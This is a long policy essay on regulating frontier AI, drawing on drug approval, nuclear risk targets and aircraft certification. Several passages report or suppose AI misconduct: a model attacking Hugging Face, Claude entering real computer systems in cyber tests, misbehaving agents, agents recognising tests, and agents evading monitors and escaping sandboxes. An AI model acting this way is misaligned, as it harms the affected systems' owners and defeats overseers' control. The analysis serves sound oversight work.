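Under staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users with limited permissions, watches what happens and then widens access. This replaces some guesses with observations. If 3,000 representative jobs produce no serious violation, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

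Staged release works for common failures, but it can't rule out a one-in-a-million catastrophe, and it gives no protection once people have downloaded a model's weights. The stages should start with use inside the company, because the model that attacked Hugging Face had not yet reached customers.

Monitoring also has to catch failures. In July Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases where Claude had entered real computer systems and found three, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

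User complaints are a useful second source but a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, 3.4% of them rated severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many jobs went well.

### When to move from one to another

A trigger is enough as long as testers can show, after allowing for their own errors, that a model lacks the dangerous ability. Once they can't, the developer should have to produce a safety case. METR's October review suggests that this point is close for misalignment, because the safety argument for Anthropic's models relied mostly on their limited capability.

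A first, limited release would be justified when outside evaluators with full access have tried and failed to disprove each main claim. The developer should also show that its monitors catch a known, high share of violations that the evaluators plant, and it should still be able to reverse any failure missed at that stage. Failures involving biological dangers may never be reversible, in which case the safety case has to be convincing before anyone outside the company gets access.

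After that, the regulator can compare the predictions with what happened. Suppose tests predicted one violation in every 1,000 jobs, but the first 10,000 jobs produced 50 instead of about 10. The tests missed something, and the developer should revisit its safety case before adding users. If the predictions proved accurate across several models and developers, the regulator would have grounds to let similar models skip a stage and to start trusting numerical estimates that it can't rely on today.

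## Should approval come before release? The record of medicines regulation

A safety case matters most when a regulator can refuse a release until the case is convincing. The FDA has had some version of that power over new medicines since 1938, so both sides of the AI argument cite its record. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering requiring that advanced models be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff then played this down, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control. In October the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also called for FDA-style approval, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*.

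### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, compares AI today with medicines just before that disaster. Congress responded to the deaths in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

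The next disaster came from thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. It caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies, most of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. But the company seeking approval had already given American doctors more than two million tablets for what it called research, and 17 babies in the United States were born with defects.

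The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments ended the automatic approval of drugs the FDA had not objected to, and gave the agency much more control over tests on people. They also required companies to show that a drug worked. This requirement went well beyond the problem that had alarmed Congress, which was thalidomide's safety, and it led to most of the later argument about the law's drawbacks.

### How a drug wins approval

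The company has to prove its case, and it normally pays for and runs the trials.

1. After laboratory and animal tests, the company tells the FDA how it plans to test the drug on people. It can begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold.
2. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to roughly 20 to 100 people to study its safety and find a suitable dose.
3. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work.
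4. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients.
5. The company submits its results, and FDA experts normally take 6 to 10 months to decide.

Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market.

FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains how the agency decides whether to approve a drug. The company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Because every drug can do harm, the agency considers a drug "safe" if its benefits outweigh its risks. Reviewers set out the evidence, the uncertainties and their conclusions under four headings, which an AI regulator could adapt.

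| Heading | What FDA reviewers consider | What an AI reviewer could consider |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | How serious the disease is and whom it affects | The problems the model would help to solve |
| Current options | How well existing treatments work | What earlier and rival models can already do |
| Benefit | The size and certainty of the effect, and who gets it | Measured gains on particular tasks |
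| Risk and its management | Side effects, misuse and ways to limit them | Dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and safeguards |

The FDA describes the final judgement as qualitative and subjective, though calculations can inform it. Reviewers accept more risk and uncertainty in a drug for a deadly disease with no good treatment than in one for a mild disease or a preventive drug that healthy people will take. They can refuse a drug that would do more harm than good among the intended patients as a whole, even if some patients would gladly risk taking it. They can also approve it only for the patients it helps most, or at a lower dose.

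Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval. It can require new studies, warnings or limits on use, and occasionally it withdraws a drug.

These later powers are weaker in practice. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a regulator has the most influence before a product goes on sale, because the company can't earn anything from it until the regulator approves it. A large technology company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. The institute also credits approval with making drug companies learn much more about their products. Frontier developers might likewise work harder to measure danger if a release depended on it.

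### Wrong approvals and wrong delays

A regulator can approve a harmful drug or hold back a good one. The second mistake attracts less blame, because patients who die waiting seem to have died of their disease. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

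In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what the 1962 law had cost. American companies had introduced an average of about 42 drugs based on new molecules each year from 1951 to 1962, but the average fell to 16 from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman attributed the fall largely to the law. He used demand for new drugs to estimate what the missing ones would have been worth to patients, and checked the results against expert opinions of drugs. He estimated that the benefits patients lost greatly exceeded the money they saved by not buying useless drugs, and that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) put the net cost in avoidable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

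A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave such studies. Economists also objected, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's paper under the same title. One difficulty with the paper is that thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. Another is that demand measures a drug's value only if doctors and patients know whether the drug works, and supporters of the law doubted that they did.

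Later economists compared the United States with Britain, where drug controls were looser in the 1960s. Research productivity fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. This suggests that Peltzman was right about the direction of the law's effect but overstated its size.

Some of the delay also came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more staff. Average review times fell from more than two years to about one, and the agency now often approves new drugs before Europe does. AI Now Institute warns that the fees also give companies influence over the agency. But an AI regulator with too few testers would probably have similar delays, whatever its legal standard.

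### How strict should the test be?

Drug trials customarily allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass by luck, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that this figure should depend on how much harm would come from approving a useless drug and from rejecting an effective one. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gives the full calculations.

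They measure a disease's severity by adding its deaths to the years patients live with disability, weighted by how bad the disability is. They then divide by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. A useless drug with side effects scores 0.07, a figure they take from national data on harm from medical treatment. Wrongly rejecting a drug for pancreatic cancer therefore does about ten times as much harm per patient as wrongly approving one.

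A trial produces a score, and the regulator approves the drug if the score is above a cut-off. Useless drugs score 0 on average, while working drugs average a higher number, *d*, which grows with the size of the trial. If a drug is as likely to work as not, the cut-off that minimises the expected harm is

cut-off = *d*/2 − ln(*r*)/*d*

where *r* is the cost of a wrong rejection divided by the cost of a wrong approval. If the two mistakes are equally costly, ln(*r*) is zero and the cut-off is halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, *r* is about 10 and the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.8. The cut-off is then about 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96, and a useless drug would pass more than a quarter of the time.

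| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate (2015 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% threshold is therefore much too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient for milder ones.

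Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer and half of them work. Using a standard trial with a 90% chance of detecting a working drug, regulators would approve 45 working drugs and about 1 useless one. Using the proposed trial, they would approve 49 working drugs and 14 useless ones. If missing a working drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one, the benefit of the 4 extra working drugs outweighs the harm of the 13 extra useless ones.

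The best false-approval rate depends heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. Raising that chance from 50% to 60% raises the rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. The model also compares single trials, whereas the FDA has traditionally wanted two, and it leaves out the fact that companies would probably submit weaker drugs if the test were lenient. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to policy, but the argument against using one standard for every disease is convincing.

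The same reasoning applies to the $50 billion model from the earlier example, which might have a hidden flaw that raises its expected loss to $400 billion. If the regulator can only allow or refuse the model, it should refuse when the chance of a flaw is above 12.5%. If it can instead order three months of testing that would settle the question, it should do so when the chance is above about 3.4%, because delaying a sound model costs much less than refusing it. An approval rule for AI should therefore require less evidence of danger to justify a short delay than to justify a refusal.

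### Faster routes and late follow-up

The FDA already accepts weaker evidence in urgent cases. In 1992, after pressure from AIDS patients, it introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a substitute measure, such as whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours, if that measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients do better.

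Emergency use authorisation requires less evidence still. In a declared emergency, the FDA can allow a product that "may be effective" if its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. In December 2020 the agency authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after the company applied, based on a trial of about 44,000 people. In March 2020 it had authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, but it revoked that authorisation in June because the drug was unlikely to work.

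Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, shows what can go wrong when a regulator approves a drug before its benefit is confirmed. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. It later found a small benefit in one but not the other. None of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted that the evidence showed the drug worked. In June 2021 the agency approved it anyway, because the drug removed amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that might contribute to the disease. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and had until 2030 to finish a trial to confirm the benefit. In 2024 it abandoned the drug and the trial, so nobody learned whether Aduhelm helped patients.

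Companies were often slow to finish confirmatory trials. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those approvals had trials past their planned completion dates. Congress then let the FDA require a company to start the confirmatory trial before approval.

An AI regulator could go further and make a provisional approval expire automatically if the developer didn't deliver the promised evidence. The deadline would have to be a few months, since a model may be obsolete within a year or so. Other institutions that can limit a product's use would also help. Few patients took Aduhelm, largely because Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials. The AI Now Institute calls doctors and insurers an important second line of defence and notes that their equivalents in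 AI are much less developed.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

In "An FDA for AI?" (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system that makes a licence depend on a required minimum of experiments. They conclude that simply copying the FDA would work badly for frontier AI. The product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some harms, and those harms may spread. Many companies may also help build and adapt a single model. But Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could overcome some of these problems.

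*Certified Safe*, published the same month, is more optimistic, arguing that developers already build models in distinct stages at which a regulator could intervene, and that few models are powerful enough to need review. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications much better than the general models they are built on.

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model, change its safeguards or connect it to new tools. A chatbot that was safe when it could only answer questions may be dangerous once it can run programs on the internet. The regulator would have to approve a particular combination of model, tools and safeguards, and specify which changes need another review, much as the FDA does for AI medical devices.

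Drug trials also study patients with a particular disease, while people use a frontier model for thousands of purposes. The AI Now Institute doubts that anyone could identify in advance every harm a general model might cause. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe for everything, but a weaker one to an approval limited to specific risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A narrow rule would also avoid most of the burden that Peltzman studied, because developers would not have to prove that a model is effective for each use.

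The institute wants regulators to demand evidence of benefits. A sensible compromise would be to require such evidence only when a developer cites a benefit as a reason to accept a risk.

A patient usually bears the risks of a drug as well as receiving its benefits, and can refuse it. The FDA does sometimes consider harm to others, as when it reviews an opioid painkiller and counts the risks of misuse and overdose among people who were never prescribed it. But the most serious harms from frontier AI would often fall on people who had no say, so a user's willingness to take a risk should count for less than a patient's does.

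Danger can also arise before a developer applies for approval, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. An approval rule limited to public release would miss such cases, just as the 1938 law missed the thalidomide tablets that American doctors handed out as research. The part of the 1962 reform most relevant to AI was probably its control over testing.

*Certified Safe* would therefore require one approval before training and another before release. It acknowledges that a company might secretly use an unapproved model internally. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests phasing in the rules, so that developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each one, and perhaps eventually need permission. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The first full review may work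 better once testers have a model to examine, just before employees give it internet access or let it work unsupervised.

Drug-style reviews would be far too slow for AI. A ten-month review could take up most of a model's useful life, and some users would turn to an unreviewed foreign model while they waited. The constitutionality of requiring approval is also disputed. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that approval would probably be an unconstitutional restraint on speech, while *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers it constitutionally sound.

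### What evidence would justify approval before release

The value of a review depends on how many dangerous flaws it would catch and whether anyone could correct them later. Suppose a one-month review of the $50 billion model costs users a twelfth of its benefits, or about $4.2 billion, and one model in ten has the hidden flaw that makes its expected loss $400 billion. A review that never rejected a sound model would then be worthwhile if it caught more than about 12% of the flawed ones.

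But if monitoring after release prevented nine-tenths of the loss, a flawed model's expected loss would fall to $40 billion, less than its benefits. A review that could only allow or refuse the model would then not be worth the delay, though one that led the developer to repair the flaw might be.

The case for approval would be stronger with evidence that outside reviewers regularly find serious flaws that developers missed. CAISI found such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. The government has now reviewed enough models to publish how many serious flaws it found and how long each review took, without revealing how to exploit the flaws. It should also report how often a model that passed later caused serious trouble. If the tests rarely predicted behaviour after release, compulsory approval would add delay and false confidence.

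How well developers have corrected failures matters just as much. If they usually noticed failures within hours and stopped them before anyone was badly hurt, there would be less reason to make every model wait for approval. Review before release would be worth much more if agents often did serious damage before anyone noticed, or if a company couldn't shut down every copy of a model, as with downloadable weights.

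## Numerical safety targets and delegated inspection: nuclear power and aviation

A regulator that reviews AI models before release still has to decide how rare a disaster must be. Nuclear reactors and airliners, whose worst failures are too rare to show up in testing, are a closer comparison here than medicines. The agencies that license reactors and airliners have used numerical targets for decades, while the FDA's final judgement on a medicine is qualitative. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also lets manufacturers' own employees do much of its checking, which is relevant because frontier developers already check most of their own work.

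### What counts as adequate protection

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but doesn't define the term. Congress left that to the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's August 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commission presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations provides adequate protection, but it can demand more if an unforeseen hazard appears. In 1990 the commissioners decided against a general definition because adequate protection was a "case by case finding" about a particular plant and site.

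A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the commission may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. Above that level, the commission can generally order a change to an existing plant only if the change would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. US chemicals law now divides the decision similarly.

For the first twenty years, engineers designed reactors to survive a list of assumed accidents and added extra barriers, without estimating how much risk remained. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced a method for estimating it. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's expert committee on reactor safety urged the commission to set numerical goals, and the commission adopted two in 1986.

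- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Americans then had roughly a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal works out to about 1 in 2 million a year. The cancer goal is about 1 in 500,000 a year.

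Nobody can observe such small risks directly, so the NRC's staff use two simpler benchmarks. Severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 years. The staff had earlier tried to define a "large release" for a stricter target of once in a million years, but gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals.

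The commission's staff use these goals mainly to judge whether the regulations are strict enough. The commission doesn't license plants by them because it judged in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain.

The goals cover only deaths. The Fukushima accident of 2011 forced more than 150,000 people from their homes, although radiation killed few people, if any. The expert committee wanted the commission to consider treating economic damage more broadly, but in 2013 the commissioners chose to update their cost-benefit guidance instead. The 1986 policy also left out sabotage, because the commission saw no basis for measuring it. An AI regulator that did the same would leave out much of the danger from misuse.

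### From a failed generator to a number

Probabilistic risk assessment connects the failure of a single part to the chance of core damage. Analysts start with an event that disturbs the plant. They draw an event tree of the systems that should respond and a fault tree of the ways each system could fail. As the NRC explains, they multiply the frequency of the first event by the probabilities of the failures that follow, then add up the frequencies of all sequences with the same outcome.

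Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid once every 25 years. The plant has two emergency generators, each with a 1-in-20 chance of failing. If both fail, operators have a 1-in-10 chance of not restoring power before the core overheats. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is

1/25 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 a year

which uses up a tenth of the 1-in-10,000 benchmark. The NRC describes two further levels of analysis. The second estimates what escapes from the plant, and the third estimates illness and contaminated land. If the containment building failed early in one case out of ten, this sequence would cause a large early release once in a million years.

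The weakest step is treating the two generators as independent. If a tenth of generator failures have a shared cause that disables both, such as bad fuel or a flood, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 140. That nearly triples the frequency of core damage. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators at once.

The operating record is a rough check on such estimates. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American benchmark, though only one of the five was in the United States.

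Estimates for particular faults can be much worse. Devanney, a critic of the method, compares the NRC's and plant owners' estimates of how much risk each of five serious faults had added. The two estimates differed by more than a factor of ten for every fault, and by a factor of 800 for one. He goes too far in concluding that the numbers are meaningless, because an assessment can rank dangers correctly even if its total is wrong. The 1975 study, for example, gave unusual weight to small leaks and operators' mistakes, and the accident at Three Mile Island four years later involved both.

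### Did the commission stop American reactors?

The NRC opened in January 1975. Its critics point out that no reactor whose owner first applied for a permit after that date entered service until Vogtle 3, in Georgia, in 2023. Contested hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent over $500 million preparing its first design for approval. It applied at the end of 2016 and received certification in January 2023. After Three Mile Island, owners also had to rebuild parts of unfinished plants to meet new requirements.

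But Vogtle's owners applied for their licence in 2008 and got it in 2012. The two reactors were not finished until 2023 and 2024, and their cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. Construction began before the designs were finished, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. Two reactors of the same design in South Carolina also had licences, but their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Ten months after NuScale's design was certified, its first customers, a group of utilities in Utah and nearby states, cancelled their project because the expected price of its electricity had risen.

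Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT studied earlier American plants and found that "soft" costs, such as supervision, accounted for over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision was done to satisfy safety rules, so the finding doesn't absolve the NRC. Still, it's hard to blame the NRC for projects that failed after it had licensed them. Regulation made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but it was one cause among several.

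### The commission's new mission and unfinished rules

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The commission now describes its task as protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which required the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order also required a "wholesale revision" of the commission's regulations, with final rules due by 23 November 2026.

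The commission missed that deadline. In March its officials still expected to meet it (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026), but by September the chairman, Ho Nieh, was saying the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

In March the commission issued its final Part 53 rule, a new route for licensing advanced reactors. Risk assessment is central to it, and applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, according to Mondaq. AI developers similarly define their own risk tiers under the European Code. But the NRC reviews an applicant's choices before it grants a licence, and some limits are fixed. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) lists a maximum dose of 25 rem over two hours at the site's edge in certain accidents,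 which is five times a nuclear worker's annual limit.

In October the commission finalised two more rules. One lets applicants reuse test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has demonstrated, as long as they identify any differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). An AI regulator could do the same when a developer wants to rely on tests of an earlier model. The other rule is meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year, partly by starting them before staff complete their technical review.

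A rule announced on 12 November narrows the expert committee's reviews to novel designs and other safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee has kept more of its work than the rule's planned title suggested in March, when the commission's list in *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* called it "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". But a duty that Congress wrote into law protected the committee less than it had seemed to in 2025.

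The commission published the largest changes this summer as proposals. One is a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). Another would end a 50-year-old principle of keeping radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable (ABC News, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). The principle closely resembles Britain's ALARP.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says the president's orders have "compromised" the commission's independence, partly by having the White House review its rules. Nieh told Murphy that the commission still makes its own decisions and would take longer than 18 months if safety required it. Both could be right, since the White House can shape the rules without interfering in decisions on individual licences.

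### Aviation's one in a billion

The FAA approves an airliner's design through type certification. The manufacturer and the agency first agree on which rules apply. The manufacturer then shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design complies. This process commonly takes five years or more. The agency approves the factory and each finished aircraft separately.

FAA rules require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which the agency interprets in its guidance as about 1 in a billion per flight hour. This limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. The guidance allows about 1 in 10 million for "hazardous" failures and 1 in 100,000 for "major" ones. No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe.

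The limit of one in a billion came from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

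Manufacturers cannot test directly whether a failure rate is below one per billion flight hours. Being 95% confident of that would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, and all the world's airliners together fly fewer than 100 million hours a year. Engineers instead estimate the rate by combining the failure rates of parts, which they know from long use. Airlines report defects, flight recorders preserve data from before a crash, and investigators publish the causes, so engineers can use each accident to correct the assumptions behind the next design.

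Where failures are common enough to count, regulators have used targets more directly. Twin-engine airliners once had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, in case one engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began allowing 120 minutes for aircraft whose engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 20,000 hours. Three years later it began allowing 180 minutes for those whose engines shut down no more than about once in 50,000 hours. Manufacturers and airlines earned longer routes by showing that their engines were reliable.

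### Designs the rules did not foresee

If a design has a novel feature that existing rules don't adequately cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it, normally after publishing a draft for comment. These have the force of regulations but apply only to that design, and they must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. The FAA can therefore deal with a new technology without waiting for a general rule or applying an old one that doesn't fit.

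How well special conditions work depends on how well people understand the new feature. In 2007 the FAA issued them for the large lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, requiring protection against overheating and fire. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice in nine days, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, so the observed rate was at least 200 times the estimate. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded the aircraft for three months while Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

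Boeing had a respected method, experienced engineers and a regulator checking its work, but it lacked experience with that kind of battery in an airliner. Frontier AI developers usually have even less experience with the systems they are about to release.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA has used private individuals to check compliance since the mid-twentieth century, because it has never had enough engineers. Since 2009 it has delegated much of this work to whole organisations. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees could approve designs on the agency's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

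Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, and it needed signals from two kinds of sensor to activate. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and let it activate on signals from a single sensor, which measured the wing's angle to the airflow.

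The FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Many of the FAA engineers responsible for the aircraft didn't know how much more powerful MCAS had become, because Boeing had not given them an updated safety assessment. The FAA group that decided on pilot training didn't know either. It agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and didn't require simulator training. Boeing had a commercial interest in this result because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

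Boeing had also classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. A House committee found that several Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew of this test, but none reported it to the agency. If Boeing had classified the activation as catastrophic, the one-in-a-billion target would have applied and ruled out reliance on one sensor.

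On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The United States grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

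In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him. Even if the pilots did deceive the FAA, that would explain only part of the failure. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported possible undue pressure. The FAA had also delegated most of the plans to Boeing and kept too few staff to notice an important change.

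### Delegation since the crashes

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it. These employees can speak to the agency directly, and managers face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including later changes. For critical design features, the FAA can't delegate the safety review until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

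These changes have helped only partly. In February 2024, experts appointed under the act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still influence their pay and layoffs. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. Inspectors can miss a manufacturing error like this even when the design is sound. The FAA limited Boeing's production and sent more of its own inspectors into the factories.

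Since then the FAA has returned some authority to Boeing in stages. It had taken back the final safety sign-off on each new 737 MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume the sign-offs in alternate weeks, with federal inspectors doing them in the others. It also renewed Boeing's wider authority to act on the agency's behalf in 2025, but for three years instead of the usual five.

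### What a numerical target for AI would need

An AI regulator could already copy the arithmetic of reactor safety. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, a monitor misses one attempt in 100, and the barrier around the agent's computer fails one time in 100. Multiplying these gives one escape per 100 million tasks, or ten a year for a company whose agents do a billion tasks a year. But the company would have 500 escapes a year if attempts subtle enough to evade the monitor also got past the barrier half the time, because the multiplication assumes that the two safeguards fail independently.

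The two safeguards are likely to fail together if developers build both with similar models. Unlike a diesel generator, an agent may also recognise a test, and its failure rate can change each time its developer retrains it.

For a numerical target to be useful, the regulator would need to define precisely the event it wanted to prevent. The NRC's trouble defining "large release" suggests that this would be hard. The regulator would also need compulsory reports of near misses and of the number of tasks agents had completed, since 50 incidents could reflect either an unsafe system or heavy use. Evaluators would have to measure how often each safeguard failed and how often several failed at once. Predictions based on those measurements would then have to prove accurate over several generations of models from different developers.

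Until then, a regulator could use a target as the NRC does, to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough. It could also set firm limits on failures that are frequent enough to measure. An agent might first be allowed to work unsupervised for an hour, then for a full day once its measured rate of unauthorised actions fell below a set level. This would be a staged release with fixed pass marks, like the rule for twin-engine aircraft.

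Neither industry sets a numerical target for deliberate misuse, so that risk needs another approach. The NRC instead specifies an attacking force that a plant must be able to repel, keeps the details secret and tests the guards with mock attacks. An AI regulator could specify an attacker with a certain budget, some training in biology and a month to work, then hire people to attempt what that attacker would. The regulator would learn whether the safeguards withstood such an attacker without estimating how many exist.

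### What would make delegation safe

Some delegation is unavoidable in AI because developers' employees know their models best and the government has few testers. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should do the first review of any new kind of capability itself, and delegate only work that people already understand. The regulator should also decide how serious each possible failure is. If a developer could classify an agent's escape from a test environment as minor, it could avoid the strictest requirements, as Boeing did with MCAS.

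A system's approval should lapse if the system becomes more powerful, as MCAS did when Boeing extended it to low speeds. The developer's employees who do the checking would need direct contact with the regulator, and protection for their pay and jobs. The regulator would need enough of its own experts to repeat a sample of their work without warning. If it couldn't afford them, it should delegate less. The same applies to outside auditors, although they at least wouldn't work for the developer.

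Aviation also has an independent crash investigator, which AI lacks. The National Transportation Safety Board does not approve aircraft or write the rules, so it can criticise the FAA without having to defend its own earlier decisions. An equivalent board for AI could have investigated the Hugging Face breach, with the power to demand OpenAI's records and a duty to publish its findings.

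## One regulator or several: the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and the American states

A regulator in Brussels has already formally questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. Frontier developers sell the same models in Europe, Britain and every American state, so several governments supervise them at once. If Congress creates a federal regulator, it will also have to decide whether the states can keep theirs.

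### The European Union's AI Office

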